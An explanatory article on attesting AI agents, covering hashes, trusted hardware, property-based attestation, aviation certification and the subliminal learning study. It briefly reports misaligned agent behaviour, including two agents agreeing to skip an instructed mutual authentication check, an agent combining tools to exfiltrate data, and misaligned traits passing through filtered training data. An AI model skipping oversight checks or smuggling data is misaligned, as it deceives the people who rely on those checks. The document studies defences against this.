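# Attestation of AI agents: certifying how an agent was made or how it behaves

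## What is the difference between attesting to an agent's process and to its properties?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act for someone, for example by searching the web, writing messages, filling in forms or spending money. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and these agents have begun to deal with other companies' agents. The other party to such a deal cannot look inside the agent, and the agent's operator has an interest in describing it favorably. An attestation is a claim about an agent that comes with evidence, so the other party can check the claim instead of taking the operator's word for it.

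Some of these claims concern how people made the agent and what they built into it, and these are comparatively easy to check. Others concern how the agent behaves, which is usually what the other side wants to know. If an agent learned its behaviour from data, nobody can reliably infer that behaviour from its components.

### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers (its weights) that training has fixed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes two layers of software around the model. The harness runs the loop in which the model plans, acts and observes the result, turning the model's text into actions and feeding the outcome back. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing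 instructions that the model reads before anything else, and grants permissions, for instance to charge a card. The agent's configuration consists of its weights, prompt, tools, permissions and control software at a given moment. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

Many agents share one model, and many users share one agent product. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore use the concept of an agent instance, a copy running for a particular user with its own tools, memory and history. Two instances of the same product can behave differently, so a certificate for the product may not hold for the instance that is negotiating.

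### A purchase between two agents

Suppose a café owner wants to buy a used espresso machine and sends a purchasing agent to negotiate with a seller's agent. She has given her agent a spending limit of 5,000 euros. She has also told it that she would pay at most 4,200 euros for this machine, and that this figure is confidential, because a seller's agent that learned it could ask for 4,200.

The buyer, or the company that operates the agent for her, is the claimant, who wants the seller to believe something about the agent. An issuer checks the claim and signs a certificate, which is a statement that the issuer found the claim to be true. The seller is the relying party, who uses the certificate to decide what to do. These roles depend on the question. When the café owner was choosing a purchasing agent, for example, its vendor was the claimant and she was the relying party.

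The two sides want different things attested. The seller wants to know which model and prompt the agent runs and how often agents like it exceed their limit, because a buyer may dispute a deal she never authorised. The buyer cares about overspending too, and wants to know how the developer trained the model, who reviewed the agent before release, and whether it will keep her maximum price secret. The seller doesn't need that last assurance and would profit if the agent revealed the price.

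These wishes correspond to three kinds of claims. Process claims are about the steps people took to train, set up, review or approve the agent. Configuration claims are about which components are present now. Property claims are about how the agent behaves. Aviation makes a related distinction between certifying how engineers developed a system and certifying how it performs.

| Claim about the purchasing agent | Kind | What a checker would need |
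|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model without using customers' private messages | Process | Records of the training run, or a witness to it |
| A security firm reviewed the agent before release | Process | The reviewer's signed statement |
| The agent runs model M with system prompt P | Configuration | A trustworthy report of what the machine has loaded |
| The agent has permission to spend up to 5,000 euros | Configuration | The current permission record |
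| The agent exceeds its limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 purchases | Property | A large sample of purchases resembling the coming ones |
| The agent does not reveal its maximum price | Property | Trials against sellers who try hard to extract it |

The rows about the spending limit are easy to confuse. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, the principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent had checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. Anyone inspecting the permission record that afternoon would have found the correct limit there, even though the agent had exceeded it.

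A claim about the limit can also reveal too much. A seller who learns that the café owner's agent may spend 5,000 euros can use that in bargaining. Reid and colleagues describe credentials with selective disclosure, which let an agent prove a narrow statement such as "sufficient funds" while keeping the account balance private. The seller could then verify that the agent has authority to pay the proposed price without learning how much more it could spend.

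Both kinds of attestation require a claim specific enough to be false. An issuer can't check a claim as vague as "the agent is trustworthy." Attestation belongs to what *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls verification, which confirms or refutes a stated claim (did this model learn from this dataset?), rather than assessment, which is open-ended (what data did this model learn from?).

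### Hashes, signatures and the history they leave out

Most of the machinery rests on two cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A seller who holds the hash of an approved system prompt can therefore recognise that prompt without reading it. (The buyer had better keep her maximum price out of the hashed text. A seller who knew the rest of the wording could hash 5,000 versions, one for every whole-euro price, in less than a second and see which one fits.)

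The issuer of a digital signature keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to verify that the issuer signed exactly this text. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) uses signatures to control when an agent can deploy new software. The agent must first collect signed statements from a testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner. A central hub looks up each issuer's registered public key, verifies the signatures, and rejects any statement that has expired or belongs to a different request. These statements are process claims, and each comes from a party that was present when the step took place.

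A valid signature shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. Reid and colleagues write that a signed activity log proves only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, not that the recorded action happened. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes how, if someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter on the machine, the same compromised software may keep producing well-formed, properly signed records that no longer match what ran.

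A hash identifies a result but not the steps that led to it. The hash of the purchasing agent's prompt is the same whether a lawyer spent a week reviewing the prompt or an intern pasted it from a forum, and the hash of the weights is the same whether or not the developer held a safety review. A relying party can hold the hashes of a dataset and a model and still have no evidence that the dataset was used to make the model. The process does not determine the result either, since two training runs that follow the same written procedure can produce different weights. Process claims therefore need their own evidence, from records or from someone who watched. *Truthful AI* (2021) warned that evaluating a training process would require significant access to the details of the system.

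The evidence is more encouraging for configuration claims. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that each organisation write its agent's approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity credential. The organisation receiving a request then compares that record with a report of what the agent is running. In their simulation, this check raised the proportion of attacks blocked from 0% to 100% for model swapping and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts. These attacks had passed every identity check because the agent's keys had not changed.

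Those numbers show that comparing fingerprints works when the report is honest. The simulation ran the agent and the check in one program, so nobody could lie about the measurement. Remote attestation is meant to get an honest report from a stranger's machine. The issuer here is also the caller's own organisation. The seller can learn from a match that the café owner's agent runs the prompt its operator approved, but that prompt may be bad. Nguyen and Husain also leave out instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, which can redirect an agent even if its configuration matches exactly.

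### Claims that straddle the line

"This agent has no payment tool" is a claim about configuration, which one can check by reading the tool list. It also seems to settle a question about behaviour, because an agent with no means of paying cannot overspend, whatever its model produces. When a missing component makes an action impossible, checking the configuration is as good as testing the agent's behaviour.

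The inference holds only if the tool list is complete and stays complete. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent can silently acquire new tools even when secure hardware attests to the program it runs. An agent can also combine tools, which Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call the composition problem. Their example is an agent that uses individually legitimate components to build a way to smuggle out data. Similarly, a purchasing agent with no dedicated payment tool can still pay if it has a web browser and a stored card number.

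"This agent passed test T" is a claim about both process and properties. It reports an event, that somebody ran T on a certain day and recorded a result, and a property, how the agent behaved on the inputs in T. The result applies only to the configuration that was tested. *Truthful AI* (2021) raised the problem of verifying that the system a developer releases to the public is the same one evaluators certified. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate whose signature covers the code hash, the model version and the version of the business rules used in testing, so that a change in any of them voids it. The proposal also sets a completeness threshold of 0.95 for certification, which no agent in its pilot study reached.

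What T covers matters as much as whether the agent passes it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certifiers should check whether an agent stays within its authorised limits as well as whether it can complete a task. It also argues that they should certify each task separately, because an agent allowed to compare products may not be allowed to buy one. A purchasing agent could pass a hard test of finding bargains without anyone having checked whether it would spend 5,001 euros when its limit is 5,000.

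### What a certificate may honestly state

Chan and colleagues give four examples of what an agent's certificate might cover: the tools it can access, its capabilities (including any gained through modification after training), how autonomously it is authorised to act, and how it handles sensitive information, such as whether it deletes confidential data from memory after use. Claims about tools and authorised autonomy concern the agent's configuration, while capabilities are a property. The handling of sensitive information could be either, depending on whether the claim is that a deletion routine is installed or that the data have been deleted. Users, deployers or outside auditors could make such claims, and a counterparty would need to verify both the claim and that the certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with.

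They add that a certificate should state only what it is feasible to know about an agent, given the state of the science. Their example of a claim that may not meet this standard is a useful bound on whether an agent will *ever* violate a safety constraint. Under this rule, a certificate for the café owner's agent could not state from tests alone that it "never exceeds its limit". It could state that the agent "exceeded its limit in 3 of 1,000 test purchases", which is less reassuring but which a certifier can defend.

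The rule also guards against a failure that Chan and colleagues illustrate with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. TRUSTe often carried out no checks, and a 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Certificates issued without checks can be worse than none, because operators with the most to hide have the strongest incentive to get them.

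Reid and colleagues define an attestation as a verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that "a counterparty can use without trusting the issuer on its word". Their examples for agents are the model version, capability bounds, the permission set and the set of guardrails. The definition fits a model version well, since the right hardware and a hash can replace a good deal of trust. It fits capability bounds less well because, as they note, one example is enough to show that a capability exists, but ruling one out would require exhaustive testing of an agent that may have an incentive to hide it. A seller who accepts a laboratory's figure for overspending has to trust the laboratory instead of the buyer.

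### The trade-off

Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish substrate attestation, which covers the code and hardware an agent runs on, from behavioural attestation, which covers what it does. For a conventional program with fixed code and a deterministic execution path, verifying the code also verifies the behaviour. An agent built on a language model decides what to do as it runs, in response to text that nobody could have listed in advance. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that a verified substrate therefore doesn't guarantee how the agent will act, and they call this gap an open problem. They cite an experiment in which two agents were instructed to authenticate each other but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction. Comparing hashes of their instructions would not have detected this, because the instructions had not changed.

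Proof of an agent's configuration doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave, but it can still be informative. A seller who has closed five hundred deals with agents of one configuration learns something from proof that the next agent has it too. How much the seller learns depends on how consistently agents with that configuration behave with new counterparties, which only evidence about behaviour can show.

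Designers have tried to address the gap in two ways. In the Agent Trust Negotiation protocol, a draft at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, agents present proof of their authority and of the integrity of their build, along with a manifest of what they are willing to do. The manifest is the part most closely related to conduct, but it is only a declaration. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes attesting whether agents' observed actions on a computing cluster satisfy constraints derived from the job they are authorised to do. This provides evidence about conduct after it has occurred.

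The seller of the espresso machine has to decide beforehand. Matching hashes would almost certainly identify the agent, but they wouldn't show whether it will stay within the 5,000 euro limit. A measured rate of overspending would be directly relevant to the seller's worry, provided that the rate still holds for this copy of the agent, in this negotiation, with a seller who wasn't part of the tests.

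## How can a stranger check which configuration an agent is running?

The seller of the espresso machine wants to know that the agent making an offer runs model M with system prompt P. Asking the agent is useless, since any agent can output "I run model M". The operator could also send the right hashes while running something else. With remote attestation, the report comes from a part of the machine that the operator can't easily tamper with. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that stays inside the chip.

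The usual hardware for this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates. Neither the operating system nor the machine's owner should be able to read or change what runs there. Intel, AMD and Arm have each designed one. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is an older chip that stores and signs hashes of a computer's software but doesn't isolate any of it.

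### From challenge to decision

Suppose the café owner's agent, model included, runs inside a TEE on a rented server. Checking it takes five steps.

1. The seller's side sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. The processor retrieves the measurement it made when the agent started, a hash that covers the software it loaded.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. The manufacturer's certificate for the signing key goes along with it.
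4. A checker verifies the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one from step 1, and compares the measurement with reference values, the hashes that approved components should have.
5. The seller decides whether to negotiate.

Without the nonce, the operator could record a good report, change the prompt and then replay the old report. Even with the nonce, the operator could keep an approved agent in the TEE to answer challenges while a different agent does the bargaining. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a mechanism that prevents this. The TEE generates a new key pair for the session, and the signed report certifies the public key. If the seller accepts only offers signed with the matching private key, every offer it accepts must come from the software in the report.

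Step 2 takes extra work because an agent has many components and a security chip has little storage. Red Hat, a software company, explains the solution in a guide to confidential computing. A TPM keeps a single value that starts at zero. Whenever a component loads, the chip replaces the value with a hash of the old value and the new component's measurement. Changing any component or the loading order changes the final value. The machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection because the checker can use it to recompute the final value and compare the result with the signed one.

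Something trustworthy has to do the measuring, so each layer of software measures the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system's core, and so on up to the agent. A tampered layer could misreport the layers above it, but the layer below it has already recorded the tampered layer's hash. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the checker has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

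### Who does what

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), the IETF's general architecture for these exchanges. It names each role in an exchange, and the names are the same on any hardware.

| Role in RATS | Job | In the espresso purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server running the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | The processor's manufacturer |
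| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected hashes | The agent's vendor, or an auditor |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A checking service the seller trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The seller |

One company can fill several roles. The architecture also separates two policies that are easy to run together. The verifier's policy determines which evidence counts as good, and the relying party's policy determines what to do about the result. A seller might deal with an unrecognised agent over a 50-euro grinder and refuse it over a 4,000-euro machine. The second policy needs teeth, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out: a verifier whose results go into a log that nobody reads has no effect on security. (The group is the industry alliance that specifies the TPM.)

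The result can reach the seller by two routes. In what RATS calls the passport model, the agent obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to one seller after another. In the background-check model, the agent hands its evidence to the seller, who forwards it to the verifier. The passport model avoids repeated appraisals. Red Hat generally prefers background checks for confidential computing because they allow access to be withdrawn at any time, for instance after someone discovers a vulnerability in a configuration that used to pass. But background checks can expose the evidence to the seller, which the café owner may not want.

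### Swapping the purchasing agent's prompt

For the purchasing agent, the approved list would contain the hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the code of each tool and the harness that runs them. The agent would receive the café owner's maximum price after launch, as ordinary input.

Suppose the operator now adds a line to the prompt: "If the seller won't lower the price, agree anyway and dispute the payment later." The prompt's hash changes, and so does the final value the hardware signs. The verifier replays the log, finds that the prompt entry matches no reference value, and returns a negative result. The seller's software can then end the session before any bargaining starts. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would have produced the same result, because a hash doesn't show how much a change matters.

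Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure caught every swapped model and altered prompt in its tests. They also found that model swaps are hard to notice any other way, because the replacement model, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its assigned task and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap.

Their tests were easier than the seller's problem, however. The simulated organisation checked its own agent just before that agent answered a request. The monitor used no signed hardware report. It identified the agent's web-search tool by its module and function name, which is weaker than hashing the tool's code because new code can keep an old name. The monitor also checked only the first agent a request reached, not later agents in the chain.

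Nguyen and Husain separately released a package that has the receiving organisation check the caller, as the seller would need to, but their attack results don't come from it. The package relies on reports from software on the caller's own host, so an operator who controls the host can falsify them. Nguyen and Husain suggest using TPMs or TEEs to fix this, but they haven't built that version.

### What trusted hardware leaves out

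Hardware makes lying harder but not impossible. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in a number of ways, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises and reject identical machines owned by others. The seller is in a worse position than a verifier that owns the machines it checks, because the buyer's operator, or a cloud company the operator chose, controls the machine.

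Side channels are a second weakness. A program's timing, memory access patterns and power use can leak information about what it is doing, even when its memory is encrypted. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside a protected environment this way. An attacker who extracts the signing key can sign reports about software that never ran. Language models mostly run on separate accelerator chips, so the protection must also cover those chips and the connection to them, which newer accelerators support.

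The measurement describes the software at launch, and keeping it true over a long negotiation takes repeated checks.

Faulty reference values, such as the hash of a bad prompt, can defeat the procedure without any attack on the hardware. Bicakci examines this problem for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants don't tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the rules it had adopted. Bicakci proposes that the agency sign a list of hashes for the model, scoring rules, prompt template and software when it adopts the policy, and enter the list in a public log so that it can't be replaced without anyone noticing.

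For each application, the TEE then signs a bundle linking the hash of the submitted file, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, the measurement of the model and rules, and the scores. An appeals board can use the bundle to verify that the declared model and rules produced these scores from this file and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. Bicakci says this wouldn't make the scores fair, because a flawed rule passes every check if it is applied consistently. An agency that maintains its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would rather give the list to an independent body. The purchasing agent's vendor would have the same conflict if it supplied the reference values for its own product. Bicakci presents only a design and leaves its running costs for others to measure.

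### When the model sits behind a provider's interface

So far, this section has covered agents whose weights are on the attested machine. Many agents instead run only light control software and send their text to a model provider over the internet. Hardware on the operator's server can measure the control software, but the operator can't hash the weights because they are on the provider's machines.

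The provider could run its model in a TEE and publish the evidence. Microsoft offers such a service on Azure, with a verifiable policy naming the approved model, software and prompt versions. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, consider such changes infeasible for most large services and look for a method that needs no cooperation from the provider. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) treats the host, the party running the control software, as the adversary.

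The scheme centres on an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and each of its tools, with an internet address for each and a method for verifying what comes from that address. The sample document describes a trading bot whose model is a dated version of GPT-4o at OpenAI's address, and includes a notary's public key. It also contains hashes of the code that turns the agent's text into web requests and reads the replies. A hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier.

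The notary takes part in the encrypted connection between host and provider. The notary and the host hold the connection's keys jointly through a cryptographic protocol, so the host can't complete the session alone, but only the host can read the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The host can then reveal selected parts of it to a seller while hiding, for example, its password for the service. Grigor and colleagues call this a Web Proof. An alternative with less overhead is for the host to route its messages through a relay in a TEE, but the relay then handles everything in plain text.

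The delays are bearable for a purchase. A short call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly, about 2 seconds through the relay and 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised call took 6.6 seconds, because each request sends the whole conversation again. Proving the model's computation mathematically would remove the need to trust the provider, but it is much slower. Grigor and colleagues put the time at around 15 seconds per unit of output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

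A Web Proof gives the seller evidence that a server at the provider's address received a request for model M and returned this text. The seller still has to trust that the server actually ran M. Grigor and colleagues assume that every service in the document behaves as specified, and they put collusion between host and provider out of scope. If the provider quietly changed the weights behind the same model name, every proof would still verify.

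The host also keeps some influence over the exchange. It can request ten replies to the seller's offer and pass on the one it prefers, and all ten would be authentic. It can also replay old proofs, because the scheme has no equivalent of the nonce. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate an agent's outputs, and leave freeing the agent from its host's influence to future work.

### Three complaints from 2004

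The idea of checking a stranger's software by its hash and the main objections to it are both over twenty years old. In 2004, when the computer industry was planning to put TPMs into ordinary PCs, Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that attesting configurations would cause problems for users and the software market.

Updates were one problem, because a TPM can seal data so that it is released only to a particular configuration. A security patch changes the configuration, and the owner loses access to her own files. Relying parties also need a new reference value for every acceptable combination of components. If ten components each have three acceptable versions, there are 3^10, or 59,049, acceptable final values. Red Hat advises verifiers to read the log and judge each component separately, which reduces the number to 30. Someone still has to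 approve all 30, and an agent's vendor may rewrite a prompt every week.

Sadeghi and Stüble also objected that attestation reveals exactly what a machine runs. An attacker who learns this doesn't have to work out which weaknesses to exploit. The café owner also faces a commercial risk, because a seller who knows the exact model and prompt could copy her agent and rehearse the negotiation many times before making an offer.

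Their remaining objection was that attestation could harm competition. No relying party can analyse every operating system at every patch level, so in practice it will accept a few common configurations and reject the rest. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that film and music companies, together with large software vendors, would use this to shut out Linux, and that sealing would let a vendor stop the free program OpenOffice from reading Word documents. An online marketplace could similarly refuse every agent not built on its owner's model and justify the refusal on security grounds.

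### Certifying properties instead

Sadeghi and Stüble observed that a relying party wants to know whether a machine has some property, such as keeping programs strictly separate from one another, and rarely cares about the configuration for its own sake. They proposed that a trusted authority examine configurations and sign certificates, each stating that configuration S has property P.

In the simplest version, the relying party sends the TPM a nonce and asks for proof of property P. The TPM checks that it has a valid certificate for P from an authority the relying party trusts, and that the configuration S in the certificate matches the one it has measured. It then signs P and the nonce, leaving S out. This answers all three complaints. After an update, the authority certifies the new configuration for the same property. The relying party never learns what the machine runs, so it can't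 use that to attack the machine or exclude a rival's product.

This version requires a more capable chip. Sadeghi and Stüble also sketched a version for existing chips, in which the machine proves cryptographically that its signed configuration is on the authority's list without revealing which entry it is. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues later developed this approach further in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*. The list has to stay secret, or a relying party could use it to demand only properties that a competitor's software lacks. The authority must also be able to revoke certificates when a new bug undermines a property it has certified.

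Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed a different solution, semantic remote attestation, in the same year. Bechtold (2005) notes in *Property-based Remote Attestation* that both proposals aim to attest a machine without disclosing its detailed configuration. Haldar and his co-authors used an ordinary hash check on one component, the Java virtual machine, which runs other programs and can enforce rules on them as they run. The relying party then needs to trust the virtual machine but can worry much less about the programs it runs. The equivalent for the café owner would be a small, attested payment program that rejects any payment above 5,000 euros, regardless of the model's output.

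Property-based attestation has no such enforcer. It depends on the authority being right that S has P. Sadeghi and Stüble left the evaluation of properties outside the scope of their paper, but suggested that it might resemble the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate products against published security requirements. They wrote that determining a configuration's properties was in practice "difficult, if not impossible", and that companies couldn't even formally specify which properties they wanted. They hoped software would one day come with machine-checkable proofs.

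A certificate's signature can be valid even if nobody has established the property it certifies. An authority could sign a certificate stating that the purchasing agent's configuration "exceeds its limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 purchases", and the seller's software would verify the signature whether or not anyone had tested the claim. The Trusted Computing Group similarly says that in today's data centres, a software hash only becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. It recommends either a single vetted audit that all customers can rely on or publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it, though it acknowledges that publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

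Updates are also a problem at this stage, because each new version of the prompt is a new configuration and the authority has to decide whether the old property still holds. An evaluator can read a patch to a conventional program and work out which functions it affects, but has no comparable way to trace what a sentence added to the purchasing agent's prompt will do to the agent's spending.

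## Does knowing how a system was built tell how it will behave?

The purchasing agent's vendor can at least document how it built the agent, including the requirements, training data and reviews. Aviation regulators approve aircraft software largely on such evidence. This works for aircraft software because engineers can link each part of a conventional program to its purpose. Nobody can do that for a trained model, and experiments since 2025 have shown that language models can learn behavior that inspecting their training data wouldn't suggest.

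### Following a requirement into the code

DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). The level determines which objectives the developer must meet and which of them need an independent check. Some objectives call for a document, such as a set of requirements, and others for a result, such as tests that cover every requirement. Verification alone has 43 objectives, and Level D software has to meet only a small subset of them.

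Tracing connects this evidence. The developer writes high-level requirements, breaks them down into low-level ones, and then writes code and tests. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) states the rule that every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code. Tracing from requirements to code reveals anything the developer forgot, and tracing in the other direction reveals code that no requirement calls for.

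Suppose the café owner's agent were a conventional program with the requirement "refuse any payment above 5,000 euros". A reviewer could follow the trace from that requirement to the line of code that compares the price with 5,000, and to the test that tries 5,001. She would then know something about how the agent would behave without having watched it bargain, because she could read what the code does.

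Even for conventional software, aviation standards do not provide certainty. ARP4754A, a companion standard for whole aircraft systems, is meant to give confidence that developers worked with enough discipline to limit dangerous errors, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). Certification experts from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault wrote the white paper.

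### Why tracing fails for learned weights

A training algorithm sets a model's weights automatically, and Dmitriev and his co-authors consider it practically impossible to map those values to particular functions. A reviewer can still trace the code that runs the network, but that code only multiplies and adds, and the weights determine whether a purchasing agent is careful or reckless.

The standard's check on testing fails for the same reason. Under DO-178C, developers check whether their tests exercise the code's structure, for instance by running every statement and taking every branch. In a conventional program, an untested branch may contain unwanted behaviour. A neural network has hardly any branches, so almost any input runs all of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% coverage. A developer could therefore meet this objective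 with a single test while learning almost nothing about the network.

They nevertheless conclude that a network can meet every objective at Level D, where a failure would have only minor consequences, provided it doesn't keep learning in flight. They classify the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, which don't have to be traced at Level D because it has no objectives for them. This may be a sound reading of the standard, but it depends on how little the standard requires at that level, and it doesn't make the network any less opaque.

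Gariel and colleagues list everything that affects a trained network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished model, and the input. If training and operation are both deterministic, nothing else matters, so a complete record of the first four would fix how the model responds to every possible input. But the record doesn't say what those responses are. A checker who had all four could rebuild the purchasing agent's model exactly, and would then have the same unreadable weights as the vendor. (Proving that such a record is true without handing over the data is a separate, cryptographic problem.)

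### Certifying by process and certifying by properties

In a white paper, Delseny and his co-authors define two approaches to certification. In process-based certification, the developer completes a prescribed development process, which counts as assurance that the product meets its requirements. In property-based certification, the developer demonstrates that the product has a prescribed set of properties. Most current standards use the first approach. With the second, it is difficult to prove that the chosen properties cover everything the certificate is meant to guarantee, and in 2021 experts hadn't agreed on an acceptable set. They treat the two approaches as compatible.

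The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began looking for such a set in 2016 and by 2019 had settled on three "Overarching Properties". *Intent* means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. *Correctness* means that the implementation performs those functions under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

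For the purchasing agent, intent would require the written instructions to capture everything the café owner wants, including things she didn't think to mention, such as not buying a stolen machine. Correctness would require the agent to follow those instructions with any seller it could reasonably be expected to meet. Innocuity would be the hardest to show, because a language model can write poems, give medical advice and imitate a lawyer, and the purchase needs almost none of this. An engineer could delete the unneeded parts of a conventional program, but in a model they share weights with the parts the agent needs.

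Delseny and colleagues object that the three properties are too abstract to apply. An applicant who wants to show "correctness" still has to decide what evidence would show it. They propose eight candidates for a more specific set for machine learning, including robustness, explainability and verifiability. Two of the eight still concern how a system is made. Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can examine how the developers built and verified the system, and data quality concerns the data they trained it on.

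### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an "abstraction layer" that would start from the existing standards, rather than from abstract properties, and extract the properties that certification requires regardless of technology. Delseny and colleagues expected that this approach would also need supplementing for machine learning.

EASA also worked with the company Daedalean on a system that recognises runways, and the project produced guidelines for "learning assurance". As Gariel and colleagues summarise them, the guidelines split verification between the data, the learning process and the finished model. Developers should be able to trace the data to its origins and show that it covers the conditions the system will meet. Training should be repeatable and should converge, meaning it settles on a stable result. The finished model has to meet its operational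 guarantees and performance targets.

In learning assurance, the developer traces each image to its source and relies on tests to show what the model learned from it, because she can no longer trace a requirement to a line of code. Gariel and colleagues add a certification dataset that developers never use in training. Ideally an independent party collects it, and at a minimum it comes from separate flights. The developer also lists the conditions the aircraft may meet, such as weather, time of day and traffic, and shows that the dataset covers them.

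That list is manageable for a camera looking for other aircraft. Gariel and colleagues could also set aside deliberate deception, reasoning that nobody can systematically alter large parts of what a camera sees in open airspace. The purchasing agent doesn't have this protection, because the seller writes much of its input and profits from its mistakes.

Progress toward a common standard for machine learning in aviation has been slow. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee to write one, and in 2021 it published a report on the gaps in existing standards. Dmitriev and colleagues warned in 2022 that reaching consensus could take many years, as it had for DO-178C. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, still based their approach on DO-178C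 and covered only Level D. They write that EASA, in its more recent guidelines, recognises that existing standards are insufficient for judging how a model behaves across varied conditions.

Their own proposal combines process and property evidence in one score out of 100. The evaluator marks development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, then weights the four marks and adds them up. A score of 90 or more earns the label "Optimal Assurance". Because the marks are added, good documentation can make up for poor behaviour. In their trial on a system that classifies military and civilian vehicles, the model met its accuracy requirements but performed worse on noisy images. A reader couldn't tell from the total alone whether the system lost points for missing documents or for failing to recognise vehicles.

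### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Developers often train language models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output, which developers commonly filter first to remove anything they don't want the student to learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that unwanted traits can get through the filter.

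Researchers instructed a model to love owls and used it as a teacher. The teacher continued sequences of numbers, producing output such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter removed anything that wasn't in a strict numerical format. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers and asked it about its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the result for several animals and trees. The students named their teacher's favourite over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself produce the preference.

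The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers its developers didn't intend. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the student still became misaligned. The student also became misaligned when the examples were the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only the correct and harmless ones. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

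The researchers then tried to detect the trait in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and showing a model the examples in its prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference. None of these methods worked reliably. They favour the explanation that the numbers carry statistical patterns that have no meaning in themselves and affect only a closely related model. A teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to a student built on the same model but not to one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

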